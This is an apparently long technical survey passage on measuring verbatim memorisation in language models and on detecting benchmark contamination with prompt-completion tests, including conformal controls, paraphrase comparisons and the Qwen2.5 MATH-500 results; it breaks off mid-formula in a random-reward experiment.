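
The prefix test counts every correct completion of training text, whatever the reason for it. A model can continue a list of rising numbers because it can count, or finish a stock phrase because the phrase is common. It can also complete a software licence it has seen in many other files, without having learned anything from the tested file. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as a rough check on how often such completions occur. Later researchers have looked for better ways to identify completions that depend on memorisation, and some have concluded that extraction is weak evidence of memorisation.

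### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted memorised passages by the likely reason a model could reproduce them. They used the published lists of 64-token sequences whose second half the Pythia models complete exactly, and divided them into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six duplicates in the training data. Typical examples are licences, website boilerplate and religious texts.
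- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a simple pattern, either a short phrase repeated over and over or a series of rising numbers.
- **Recollection:** the sequence fits neither description.

Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model. Recollection grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction hardly grew, so the smallest model could already continue simple patterns almost as well as the largest. Counting and repetition therefore explain little of the growth in extraction.

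Prashanth and colleagues also used the groups to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise. Their predictions were more accurate when they fitted a separate statistical model to each group than when they fitted one model to all the sequences.

The rule for reconstruction is narrow, though, and much of the code in the recollection group follows templates that it does not cover. Much of the prose in that group is legal or religious text that is likely to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised small differences between versions, such as two translations of the same verse. The model may also be predicting some of these sequences from the other versions. The classification depends on features of the text, so it cannot show what the model would have written if it had never seen a particular sequence.

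### Discounting common suffixes

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* describes a test of whether a suffix depends on its own prefix. If a model gives "John Doe" a high probability after "The murder was committed by", the reason may be that "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. For a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, the test has two conditions:

- P(*s* | *p*) > *m*
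- P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*

The first condition requires the model to have a reasonable chance of producing the suffix after its true prefix. In the second condition, P(*s*) is the average probability of the same suffix after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The researchers estimated it from 5,000 such prefixes. They set *m* at 0.01 for four-token names and 0.0001 for 50-token suffixes. They set *n* separately for each model by averaging the ratios of suffixes known to be easy to predict.

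In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure comes from the four-token names, many of which belonged to countries, politicians and celebrities. The researchers also tested 1,000 sequences from a public extraction challenge, each with a 50-token suffix and known to occur only once in the Pile. About 40% of the extractable ones failed the second condition, so a passage that is unique in the training data can still have a fairly common ending.

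To validate the ratio, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorisation, which requires retraining a model without the passage. For 50 passages and a small GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.71. The ratio is therefore a reasonable way to rank passages, but the 55–90% range depends on the choice of *n*, and that choice does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

A model may also have learned something specific from its training data even when the ratio is low. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scored only 3.0, compared with 3,358 for a phrase about "misguided members of the Autonomie Club", but no model could produce Jaworski's name without having seen it somewhere. The low score suggests only that the model could have produced the phrase without seeing this particular sentence.

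### Removing text and retraining

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a passage is to remove the passage and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this for many thousands of passages at once:

1. They trained models with between about 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
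2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 sequences and the largest 175,813.
3. They removed all the completed sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

When they removed only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the removed sequences. They then tried stricter filters. The strictest filter removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. This removed about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter, and the new model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

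The surviving sequences were mostly unremarkable. Several came from a genealogy website that uses the same questions on every page and changes only the surname. The prompt contains the surname, so a model that has seen other pages from the site can fill in the rest. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for texts similar to a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies of all of them. After the strictest filter, the survivors were more often patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage without a near-copy or a recognisable pattern to work from.

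Near-copies are probably common among the sequences that models complete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a version of the same experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the sequences the model completed were licences and other boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce this effect deliberately. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one experiment, every token had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one, so each version kept only scattered fragments of the text, though together the versions contained all of it. After fine-tuning on them, even a model with 500 million parameters could complete the original word for word.

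Liu and colleagues conclude that a correct completion does not prove that a passage was in the training data, at least when being "in" the data is defined by shared runs of tokens, as it usually is.

### Equal extraction rates for seen and unseen text

Morris and colleagues object more broadly that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any string, so the output alone does not prove memorisation. Requiring the prompt to be the true prefix helps, but still does not separate memorisation from good prediction.

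Morris and colleagues trained small models on 64-token sequences from web datasets of different sizes. They removed duplicates carefully, because cutting documents to this length would otherwise have left 1–2% of the sequences duplicated. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. The extraction rate fell as the training sets grew, then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 unseen test sequences. Morris and colleagues conclude that, in a large enough deduplicated dataset, generalisation accounts for all successful extraction.

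They propose measuring memorisation in bits instead. A text to which a model gives probability *P* can be compressed to about −log₂ *P* bits. Their measure is the number of bits that the model under test saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

unintended memorisation = log₂ *P*(model) − log₂ *P*(reference), or zero if this is negative.

If the tested model gives a passage a probability of 2^−20 and the reference model gives it 2^−50, the tested model has memorised 30 bits of the passage. If both models can work out the answer to a sum, the difference is close to zero. The result depends heavily on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included the tested model's training data. These may have memorised some of the same passages, which would make the measured memorisation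 too low.

### The dispute over near-copies

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither Liu and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues removed near-copies of training text from the sequences they treated as unseen. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if the data contain either the passage or a text within a chosen number of edits of it. Under this definition, a model that completes a passage because it trained on near-copies has memorised training text, so the completion is not a counterexample. They also consider the general conclusion too strong, because one procedure's failure to separate memorisation from prediction does not show that a different procedure, which researchers have checked against unseen text, also fails.

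The reply deals well with the 40% of sequences that survived exact removal, and the search by Liu and colleagues supports it. On this point the two papers mostly disagree about terms. Liu and colleagues treat the near-copies as evidence that the usual definitions of membership are inadequate, and Cooper and colleagues adopt a broader definition. (Percy Liang is an author of both papers.)

Near-copies are a less convincing explanation for the 1% that remained after the strictest filter, since many of those sequences were simple patterns. Models complete some training text without having memorised it, and the only way to measure how much is to test them on similar unseen text.

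The reply is also an incomplete answer to Morris and colleagues, who had removed duplicates. Neither paper reports how many near-copies Morris and colleagues' training and test sequences shared. Near-copies could explain why the extraction rate levelled off above zero, but so could ordinary prediction. A better reason not to generalise from this experiment is that its training sets contained no repeated sequences, whereas in real training data a large share of extraction comes from text with many copies. The result is good evidence that small models rarely memorise a web passage that appears only once in a very large dataset, but weak evidence about whether they memorise widely copied text, such as a licence or a popular novel.

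Broadening the definition of membership also weakens what an extraction can prove. The extraction can show that a model trained on a passage or something very similar, but not which copy the developer used. An essayist whose work appears on many websites could show that a model had memorised the essay, but not that the developer had copied it from the essayist's own site. Under any definition, a retrained model may still be able to reproduce a document that the developer removed from the training data.

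### Testing unseen text

One way to find out how often a procedure succeeds without memorisation is to run it on text the model has not seen. Hayes and colleagues did this informally with unseen emails. Their check did not give a rule for how probable a particular email must be to count as memorised, and emails from different collections may not be equally predictable.

Cooper and colleagues show why the comparison matters even for tests that seem demanding. One method searches for a prompt that makes a model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version, they found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the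 model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky quotation, but finding a shorter prompt for it is not evidence that it did.

These results support Morris and colleagues' claim that prompts can make a model produce text it has not memorised, but testing on unseen text reveals this problem, so researchers can correct for it.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test with a chosen false-positive rate. It comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that relies on the ranks of scores and needs no assumptions about the shape of their distribution. The test works as follows:

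1. Choose the candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Collect *N* controls. These are passages of the same kind, length and format, from the same type of source, that are not in the training data even as near-copies.
3. Score every passage by the same procedure. The score is usually the probability of the suffix given its prefix.
4. Choose a maximum false-positive rate, α, without looking at the scores.
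5. For each candidate, calculate a p-value: (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1).
6. Call the candidate memorised if its p-value is at most α. Otherwise, make no claim about it.

The last two steps are equivalent to setting a threshold at the *K*-th highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down to a whole number. A candidate must score strictly higher than this threshold to pass.

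With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, *K* is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. The table shows four possible results.

| Candidate's score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above every control | 0 | 0.001 | Memorised |
| Between the ninth- and tenth-highest controls | 9 | 0.010 | Memorised |
| Equal to the tenth-highest control | 10 | 0.011 | No claim |
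| Between the 50th- and 51st-highest controls | 50 | 0.051 | No claim |

To see why the false-positive rate is 1%, suppose the candidate was not in the training data. Its score is then one of 1,000 scores from the same kind of unseen text, and it is equally likely to have any rank from first to last. The chance that it ranks in the top ten is 10 in 1,000. (Ties can only make the rate lower.)

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee is 0.1%, which requires a candidate to beat every control. At any lower rate, *K* would be zero and no candidate could pass.

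The 1% false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. If the scores are independent, the true rate will lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of such sets. This average rate applies to each passage separately, so a test of 10,000 unseen passages would still wrongly class about 100 as memorised.

### The exchangeability assumption

The rank argument holds only if the scores are **exchangeable**, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. In practice, a candidate that was not in the training data must look like another draw from the distribution that produced the controls.

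This assumption can fail if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to memorisation. For example, text written after a model's training may mention new people and events. The control scores, and therefore the threshold, will then be too low, and the test's false positive rate will be higher than stated.

Contaminated controls cause the opposite error, making the test miss some memorised candidates. A recent encyclopedia entry may reuse an older one, and a new novel may quote a poem. If the model has memorised the older text, the control gets a high score and raises the threshold that candidates must pass.

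Good controls do not always exist. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester would have to use other mystery stories or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester clearly states what the controls were. Higher scores for the Holmes stories than for these controls are weaker evidence of memorisation if Conan Doyle's style is unusually easy to predict.

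The guarantee covers only false positives, and the test may miss any number of memorised passages.

### Why a lower rate can be better evidence

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B and the two sets of Wikipedia passages described earlier, using the later set as controls. With greedy decoding, each passage scores either 1 or 0, so there is only one useful threshold. For the second half of the table, they used extraction probabilities under top-40 sampling and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%.

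| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding: training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Greedy decoding: false-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the training rate | 24% | 5% |
| Probability threshold | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorisation rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the greedy rate for training passages is 7.54%, ten times the rate with 50-token suffixes. Someone who tested only training passages would attribute all 7.54% to memorisation, but the floor, the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee, is about a quarter of that rate. With 50-token suffixes, the floor is about a twentieth of the training rate, so each success is much better evidence of memorisation.

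A longer suffix gives a model that has not memorised a passage more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model predicts each token correctly with probability 0.95 if it has memorised the passage and 0.7 if it has not. Memorisation then makes the model about 21 times as likely to reproduce a 10-token suffix, and about 4 million times as likely to reproduce a 50-token suffix. However, the chance of reproducing a memorised suffix falls from 60% at 10 tokens to 8% at 50.

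The short test may still detect more memorised passages in total. Subtracting the floor leaves 5.7 percentage points for 10-token suffixes and 0.7 for 50-token suffixes. However, the two lengths have very different false-positive rates, so these figures do not compare them fairly.

Cooper and colleagues use extraction probabilities to define a fairer measure, the **calibrated memorisation rate**. It is the share of training passages above a probability threshold minus the share of unseen passages above it (the false-positive rate). With 10-token suffixes, so many unseen passages are easy to complete that a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. With 50-token suffixes, a probability of about 1 in 110,000 is enough. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured memorisation is two and a half times as high with the longer suffixes.

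Even these figures are probably too low, because 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing these 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allow, about 0.02%. A few bad controls can therefore cause a strict test to miss most of the memorisation it would otherwise find.

The calibrated rates also help show whether larger models memorise more or only predict better. Cooper and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 using plain sampling and the cleaned controls. They used a separate threshold for each model, which was stricter for models that were better at predicting unseen text.

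| False-positive rate chosen | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models both had clearly higher rates than the 7-billion-parameter model. The two were indistinguishable at the strictest setting, but the 32-billion-parameter model had a higher rate at the other two settings. Better prediction therefore does not explain all of the size effect.

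### Matching books by the same author

A question about a single book needs a different comparison, because there is no larger population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with books the same authors published after the model was trained. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in each book.

The highest score in the newer book shows how high a probability the model can assign to the author's prose without having memorised it. The researchers first removed quotations from older works, such as the repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then rounded the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten and used the result as the threshold for the older book. The table shows how much of each older book lies in at least one suffix that scores above the threshold, and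 how much still does when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share above it | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
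| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Effectively none | – |

Probabilities this small can still be evidence of memorisation. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10^−21 averages about 0.38 per token, which is high for fiction. More than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that scored above that level, but nothing that Dan Brown himself wrote in *The Secret of Secrets* did.

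Being in the training data is not enough to produce a high score. Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data too, but only one of its suffixes scored above the threshold, and its scores were distributed almost exactly like those of Finder's later book.

The thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their text, so they are not exchangeable, and each threshold depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book. A different control could have given a higher threshold. In earlier tests on another unseen novel, with prefixes of up to 800 tokens instead of 50, the highest probability was around 10^−16. With that value as the threshold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* would still pass, so the main result for that book does not depend on the exact threshold.

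### A revised definition of extractable memorisation

Since nobody could generate a passage with a probability of 10^−21 in practice, Cooper and colleagues propose that a passage is **extractably memorised** only if it meets two conditions:

- its score is above a threshold set with matched text that the model has not seen;
- a fixed procedure would produce it within *n* attempts with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

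The tester chooses *n* and δ. The procedure can be random sampling or another method of similar cost, such as a beam search.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of a 95% chance of success in 100,000 attempts, which requires a passage to have a probability of at least about 1 in 33,000 per attempt. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, as mentioned earlier, or 18.7% if the output may differ from the original by up to five token edits.

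For short suffixes, the first condition is stricter. If OLMo 2 gives a 10-token suffix from Wikipedia a probability of 0.5, a user could generate it in a couple of attempts. It still would not count as extractably memorised, because too many unseen passages have suffixes that are just as easy to generate.

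## Prompt-completion tests for benchmark contamination

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score through recall. One way to test for it is to give the model the first part of a problem and check whether it writes the rest.

A training set can be contaminated by an exact copy of a test item, a paraphrase, the document the item came from, or an online discussion of the benchmark. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that each inflates scores to a different degree. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of a question alone from leaks of a question with its answer. A model can memorise a test item without scoring higher as a result, so evidence of recall is not enough to determine how much a score is inflated.

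### Searching the data or questioning the model

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI looked for long runs of words that the training data of GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared with benchmarks, and searched GPT-4's data for matching strings. Outsiders can now search public datasets with an index such as infini-gram.

Most developers keep their training data secret, however, so only they can run the search. The search also misses reworded items. *Excess Separability* cites experiments in which a search for shared wording missed paraphrased test questions that still raised the scores of models trained on them.

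Researchers who cannot see the training data have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Some methods use the probabilities the model gives to a test item, or compare the probability it gives to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to a shuffled version. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) argues that methods of this general kind detect contamination poorly, citing a study of attempts to tell whether a text was in the training data. A long exact completion is stronger evidence than a slightly raised probability. Completion tests also need only the model's output, so they work on commercial products that do not reveal probabilities.

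### From training passages to test items

Carlini and colleagues took passages they knew were in the Pile and measured how many a model could complete. Contamination testers instead treat a successful completion as evidence that the item was in the training data. This inference is sound only if the model would rarely complete an item it had not been trained on.

The prompt is usually a fraction of the item instead of a fixed number of tokens, so the remainder varies in length. A cut at 60% leaves 40 words of a 100-word problem but only eight of a 20-word one. Many testers also accept approximate matches, since a benchmark may appear in the training data in a slightly different format.

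Not all of these tests derive from the 2022 paper. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) explicitly adopts that paper's definition, but uses it to measure recall of known fine-tuning data. *PromptArmor* (2025), which is mainly about defending AI systems against malicious instructions, includes a check for benchmark memorisation and credits the method to the GPT-2 extraction study, as adapted by later researchers.

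The three designs described below only resemble the prefix test. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, cite the 2022 paper as work in a related field. Their closest predecessor, they say, is a method of asking ChatGPT to write out the first items of a dataset. Xu and colleagues cite only the GPT-2 study, in passing, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cite neither paper.

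Completion tests also appear as side checks in papers about other subjects. Two examples are *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) and *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images.

| Test | Shown to the model | To be reproduced | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Start of a known training passage | Next 50 tokens | Exact match |
| *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* | First half of an exam question | Second half | Similarity above a threshold, based on edit distance |
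| Golchin and Surdeanu | Start of an item, with the dataset's name and any label | The rest | ROUGE-L, BLEURT or a judgement by GPT-4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Question and answer, up to five random points | Next 5 or 10 tokens at each point | Mainly exact match, compared with paraphrases |
| *PromptArmor* | Start of an item, cut at a random point | The rest | Edit similarity above 0.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | First 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem | The rest | Exact match and ROUGE-L |
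| *KMMMU* | First 35% of a question, with its image | The rest | A judgement by Gemini 2.5 Flash |

A failed completion can be hard to interpret. In the *KMMMU* test, three leading models mostly refused or wrote poor continuations, even when the prompt named the exam and the year. The paper reasonably concludes that there is no strong evidence of memorisation, but a refusal is not evidence that a model has never seen the question.

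### Naming the dataset in the prompt

Golchin and Surdeanu wanted a cheap test for chat models whose training data was secret. They took seven public datasets and drew ten items at random from each of two parts, usually the training and test sets. For each item, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two kinds of prompt:

- The **guided instruction** names the dataset and the part, gives the start of the item and its label, and asks for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset.
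- The **general instruction** gives the same start and label but only asks the model to complete the text.

They then tried two rules for deciding whether a whole part of a dataset was contaminated. The first compares average similarity to the true remainder under the two prompts, and reports contamination if similarity is significantly higher with the guided prompt. Similarity is measured by either ROUGE-L or BLEURT, a score that also takes meaning into account. The second uses only the guided prompt. GPT-4, given a few examples of human judgements, looks for copies among the ten items, and the rule reports contamination if it finds at least one exact copy or two near-exact copies.

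Naming the dataset in the prompt raised GPT-4's average ROUGE-L score from 0.26 to 0.59 on the training part of WNLI, a set of sentence pairs that test pronoun understanding, but only from 0.15 to 0.17 on Yelp reviews. Under the second rule, GPT-4 appeared to have been trained on both parts of WNLI and of AG News (news articles), the test part of XSum (news summaries), and the training parts of two other datasets.

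Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain an improvement under the guided prompt, but one of their own examples casts doubt on this. In this WNLI item, the first sentence says that a dog chased a cat up a tree and that "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly completed the second as "The cat waited at the top." Many WNLI items replace a pronoun with the noun it stands for, so a model that knew the format could have worked out this sentence without having memorised it. Besides naming the dataset, the guided prompt also demands an exact match, which the other prompt does not. An improvement is still evidence that the model knows something about the dataset, but it is weaker evidence that the model has seen a particular item.

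The second rule agreed with human experts on all 14 parts for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The experts reached their verdicts by reading the completions and applying the same rule, so the agreement shows only that GPT-4 can recognise a copy about as well as a person can. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the verdicts against the training data.

Two further experiments are more informative because the models were known to have been trained on the data being tested. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets that had seemed clean, and the model then reproduced at least one item exactly from each. They also tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found near-exact copies. OpenAI had disclosed that part of the GSM8K training set was in GPT-4's training data. Both results confirm that the method can detect real exposure, though text from recent fine-tuning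 is probably easier to recall than text that appeared once, early in a long training run.

Ten items are also too few to detect light contamination reliably. If a model could reproduce 5% of a test set's items from memory, a sample of ten would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of containing at least one of them.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers hid one option of a multiple-choice question and prompted models to supply it. Accuracy was low and similar across models, so the test did not identify which ones were contaminated.

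### Comparing a benchmark with paraphrases of itself

A model that is good at maths will also predict maths text well, so accurately predicting a benchmark's wording is not necessarily a sign of memorisation. Xu and colleagues tried to correct for this by rewriting each benchmark. If a model predicts the original wording much better than a paraphrase of equal difficulty, it may have seen the original.

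Their test, BenBench, works as follows:

1. Join each question to its answer and pick five starting points in the combined text at random.
2. At each point, give the model everything before it and generate the next five tokens by greedy decoding.
3. Calculate the share of these five-token runs that match the original exactly.
4. Repeat with three paraphrased versions written by GPT-3.5, and average the results.
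5. Calculate the relative drop, δ = (original accuracy − paraphrase accuracy) / original accuracy.
6. Do this for the benchmark's training set and its test set, and subtract the second drop from the first.

For example, a model that predicts 38.47% of runs in the original and 21.52% in the paraphrases has a δ of 16.95 / 38.47, or 44%. The last step is meant to cancel any bias from the paraphrasing, since GPT-3.5 may write sentences that are harder to predict. A large positive difference suggests that the model was trained on the training set but not the test set. Developers may legitimately use a benchmark's training set, but comparisons are unfair if only some developers do so without reporting it.

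Xu and colleagues first checked the method by training Mistral 7B on 1,000 benchmark items and comparing these with 1,000 unseen ones. They then tested 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The models with the largest differences included Aquila2 and InternLM-2, and their developers have reported known or suspected exposure to GSM8K. Early Llama models and Mistral 7B had differences close to zero.

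A difference close to zero can also mean that a model saw both sets. To check for this, the researchers counted the items for which a model predicted all five runs. Qwen 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, did so for 223 GSM8K training problems, 67 from the MATH training set and 25 from the MATH test set, out of at most 3,000 problems from each set.

The 25 test problems suggest contamination but do not prove it. If a model predicted each run independently with a probability of 21.5%, as in the example above, it would get all five right for only one or two problems in 3,000. But some problems are far more predictable than others, which would raise the number. Five short runs, each with the correct text supplied before it, are also much easier to produce than one unbroken run of 25 tokens. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) provides some independent support. It used a different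 test, based on the probabilities of multiple-choice items, and also reported a high risk of leakage in several benchmarks for the Qwen family.

Exact matching can fail completely when the benchmark's format has been changed. Aquila2-34B, for example, was accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, but it consistently wrote "The answer is" where the original answers have the marker "####", presumably because its developers had reformatted the data. Looser scoring helps with small changes, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss reworded or reformatted benchmarks.

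### Completing competition problems

Wu and colleagues used a simpler test to investigate Alibaba's later Qwen2.5 models, which many researchers were using to study mathematical reasoning. They gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem as plain text, without chat markers, and decoded greedily. They then measured the share of problems for which the model reproduced the remaining text, which they called the partial-prompt completion rate.

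One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems taken from MATH, asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question about divisors.

The table gives the percentage of problems completed exactly by the maths version of Qwen2.5 and by Llama 3.1 8B. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

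| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 40% shown | 60% | 80% | Llama 3.1 8B: 40% shown | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
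| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 exactly and Llama completed 19. Neither model completed any problems from the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which serves as a non-training control because it came out after both models were released.

AIME provides a better-matched control because the 2024 and 2025 problems come from the same competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025, which could not have been in its training data. If the two sets were equally easy to complete, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

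ROUGE-L scores are consistent with the exact matches. When prompted with 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78 out of 100 on MATH-500 and 33 on LiveMathBench, where Llama scored 32. A model therefore scores about 30 on unseen maths problems just by continuing them plausibly.

The results are less clear when the prompt contains 80% of the problem, since both models completed some AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench problems. With so little text left, a model can sometimes guess the ending. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) examines this weakness but finds no false positives for exact matches when the prompt contains 60% of the problem or less, which supports the main result.

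Other Qwen models behaved similarly. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the problems, less than half as many as the maths version of the same size. In the next generation, Qwen3, the rate rose with size, from 21.8% at 4 billion parameters to 43.6% at 14 billion. These figures are for the base models. The versions trained further for use as assistants completed only 5% to 7%, so testing those alone would have missed most of the evidence.

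### Answering incomplete problems

Wu and colleagues also checked how often a model produced the correct final answer when given only part of the problem. The table shows the results for MATH-500 with greedy decoding and no chat formatting.

| Model | Whole problem | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 53.8% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
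| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% |

The paper contrasts Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% with Llama 3.1 8B's 2.4%. This comparison is weak because that Llama model solved only 1.6% of the problems even when given their full text. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better reference. When given 60% of each problem, it kept about a third of its score on the full problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters.

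On the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 problems correctly, whether it was given the whole problem or only 40% of it. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when given the whole problem, one when given 80% of it and none when given less.

A model that correctly answers an incomplete problem may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it in the ordinary way, without having memorised the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly and answered 53.6% correctly from the incomplete text. If it solved the problems it completed exactly at its usual rate of 72.2%, they would account for correct answers to about 39% of all the problems (0.546 × 0.722). The remaining correct answers could come from near-exact completions, from memorised answers, or from the recalled problems being easier than average.

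It is therefore hard to convert a completion rate into a corrected benchmark score. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) attempts this by applying the 54.6% rate to the 393 MATH-500 problems its base model solved, and concludes that contamination may have helped with at most 214 of them. But the calculation assumes that the model solved recalled and unrecalled problems at the same rate. If it solved recalled problems more often, as one would expect, the number could be as high as 273. It could also be much lower, since the model may be able to solve some of the problems it remembers without relying on memory.

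### Gains from random rewards

The completion test was part of an attempt to explain why Qwen models improved on standard maths benchmarks even when trained with random or wrong rewards. Other researchers had reported this finding, and Llama models had gained little or nothing. The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. A program normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

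Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 and considered two explanations. Either the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised solutions, or Qwen was so good at maths that almost any training would bring out its ability.

Some of the improvement came from learning to handle the prompt format. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat formatting and 72.2% without it. A model that learned only to handle the formatting would therefore seem to have improved by more than 20 percentage points.

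To separate the two main explanations, the researchers needed problems that no model could have memorised. They wrote a program that builds arithmetic expressions at random from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and a true answer *b*, the reward was

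*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

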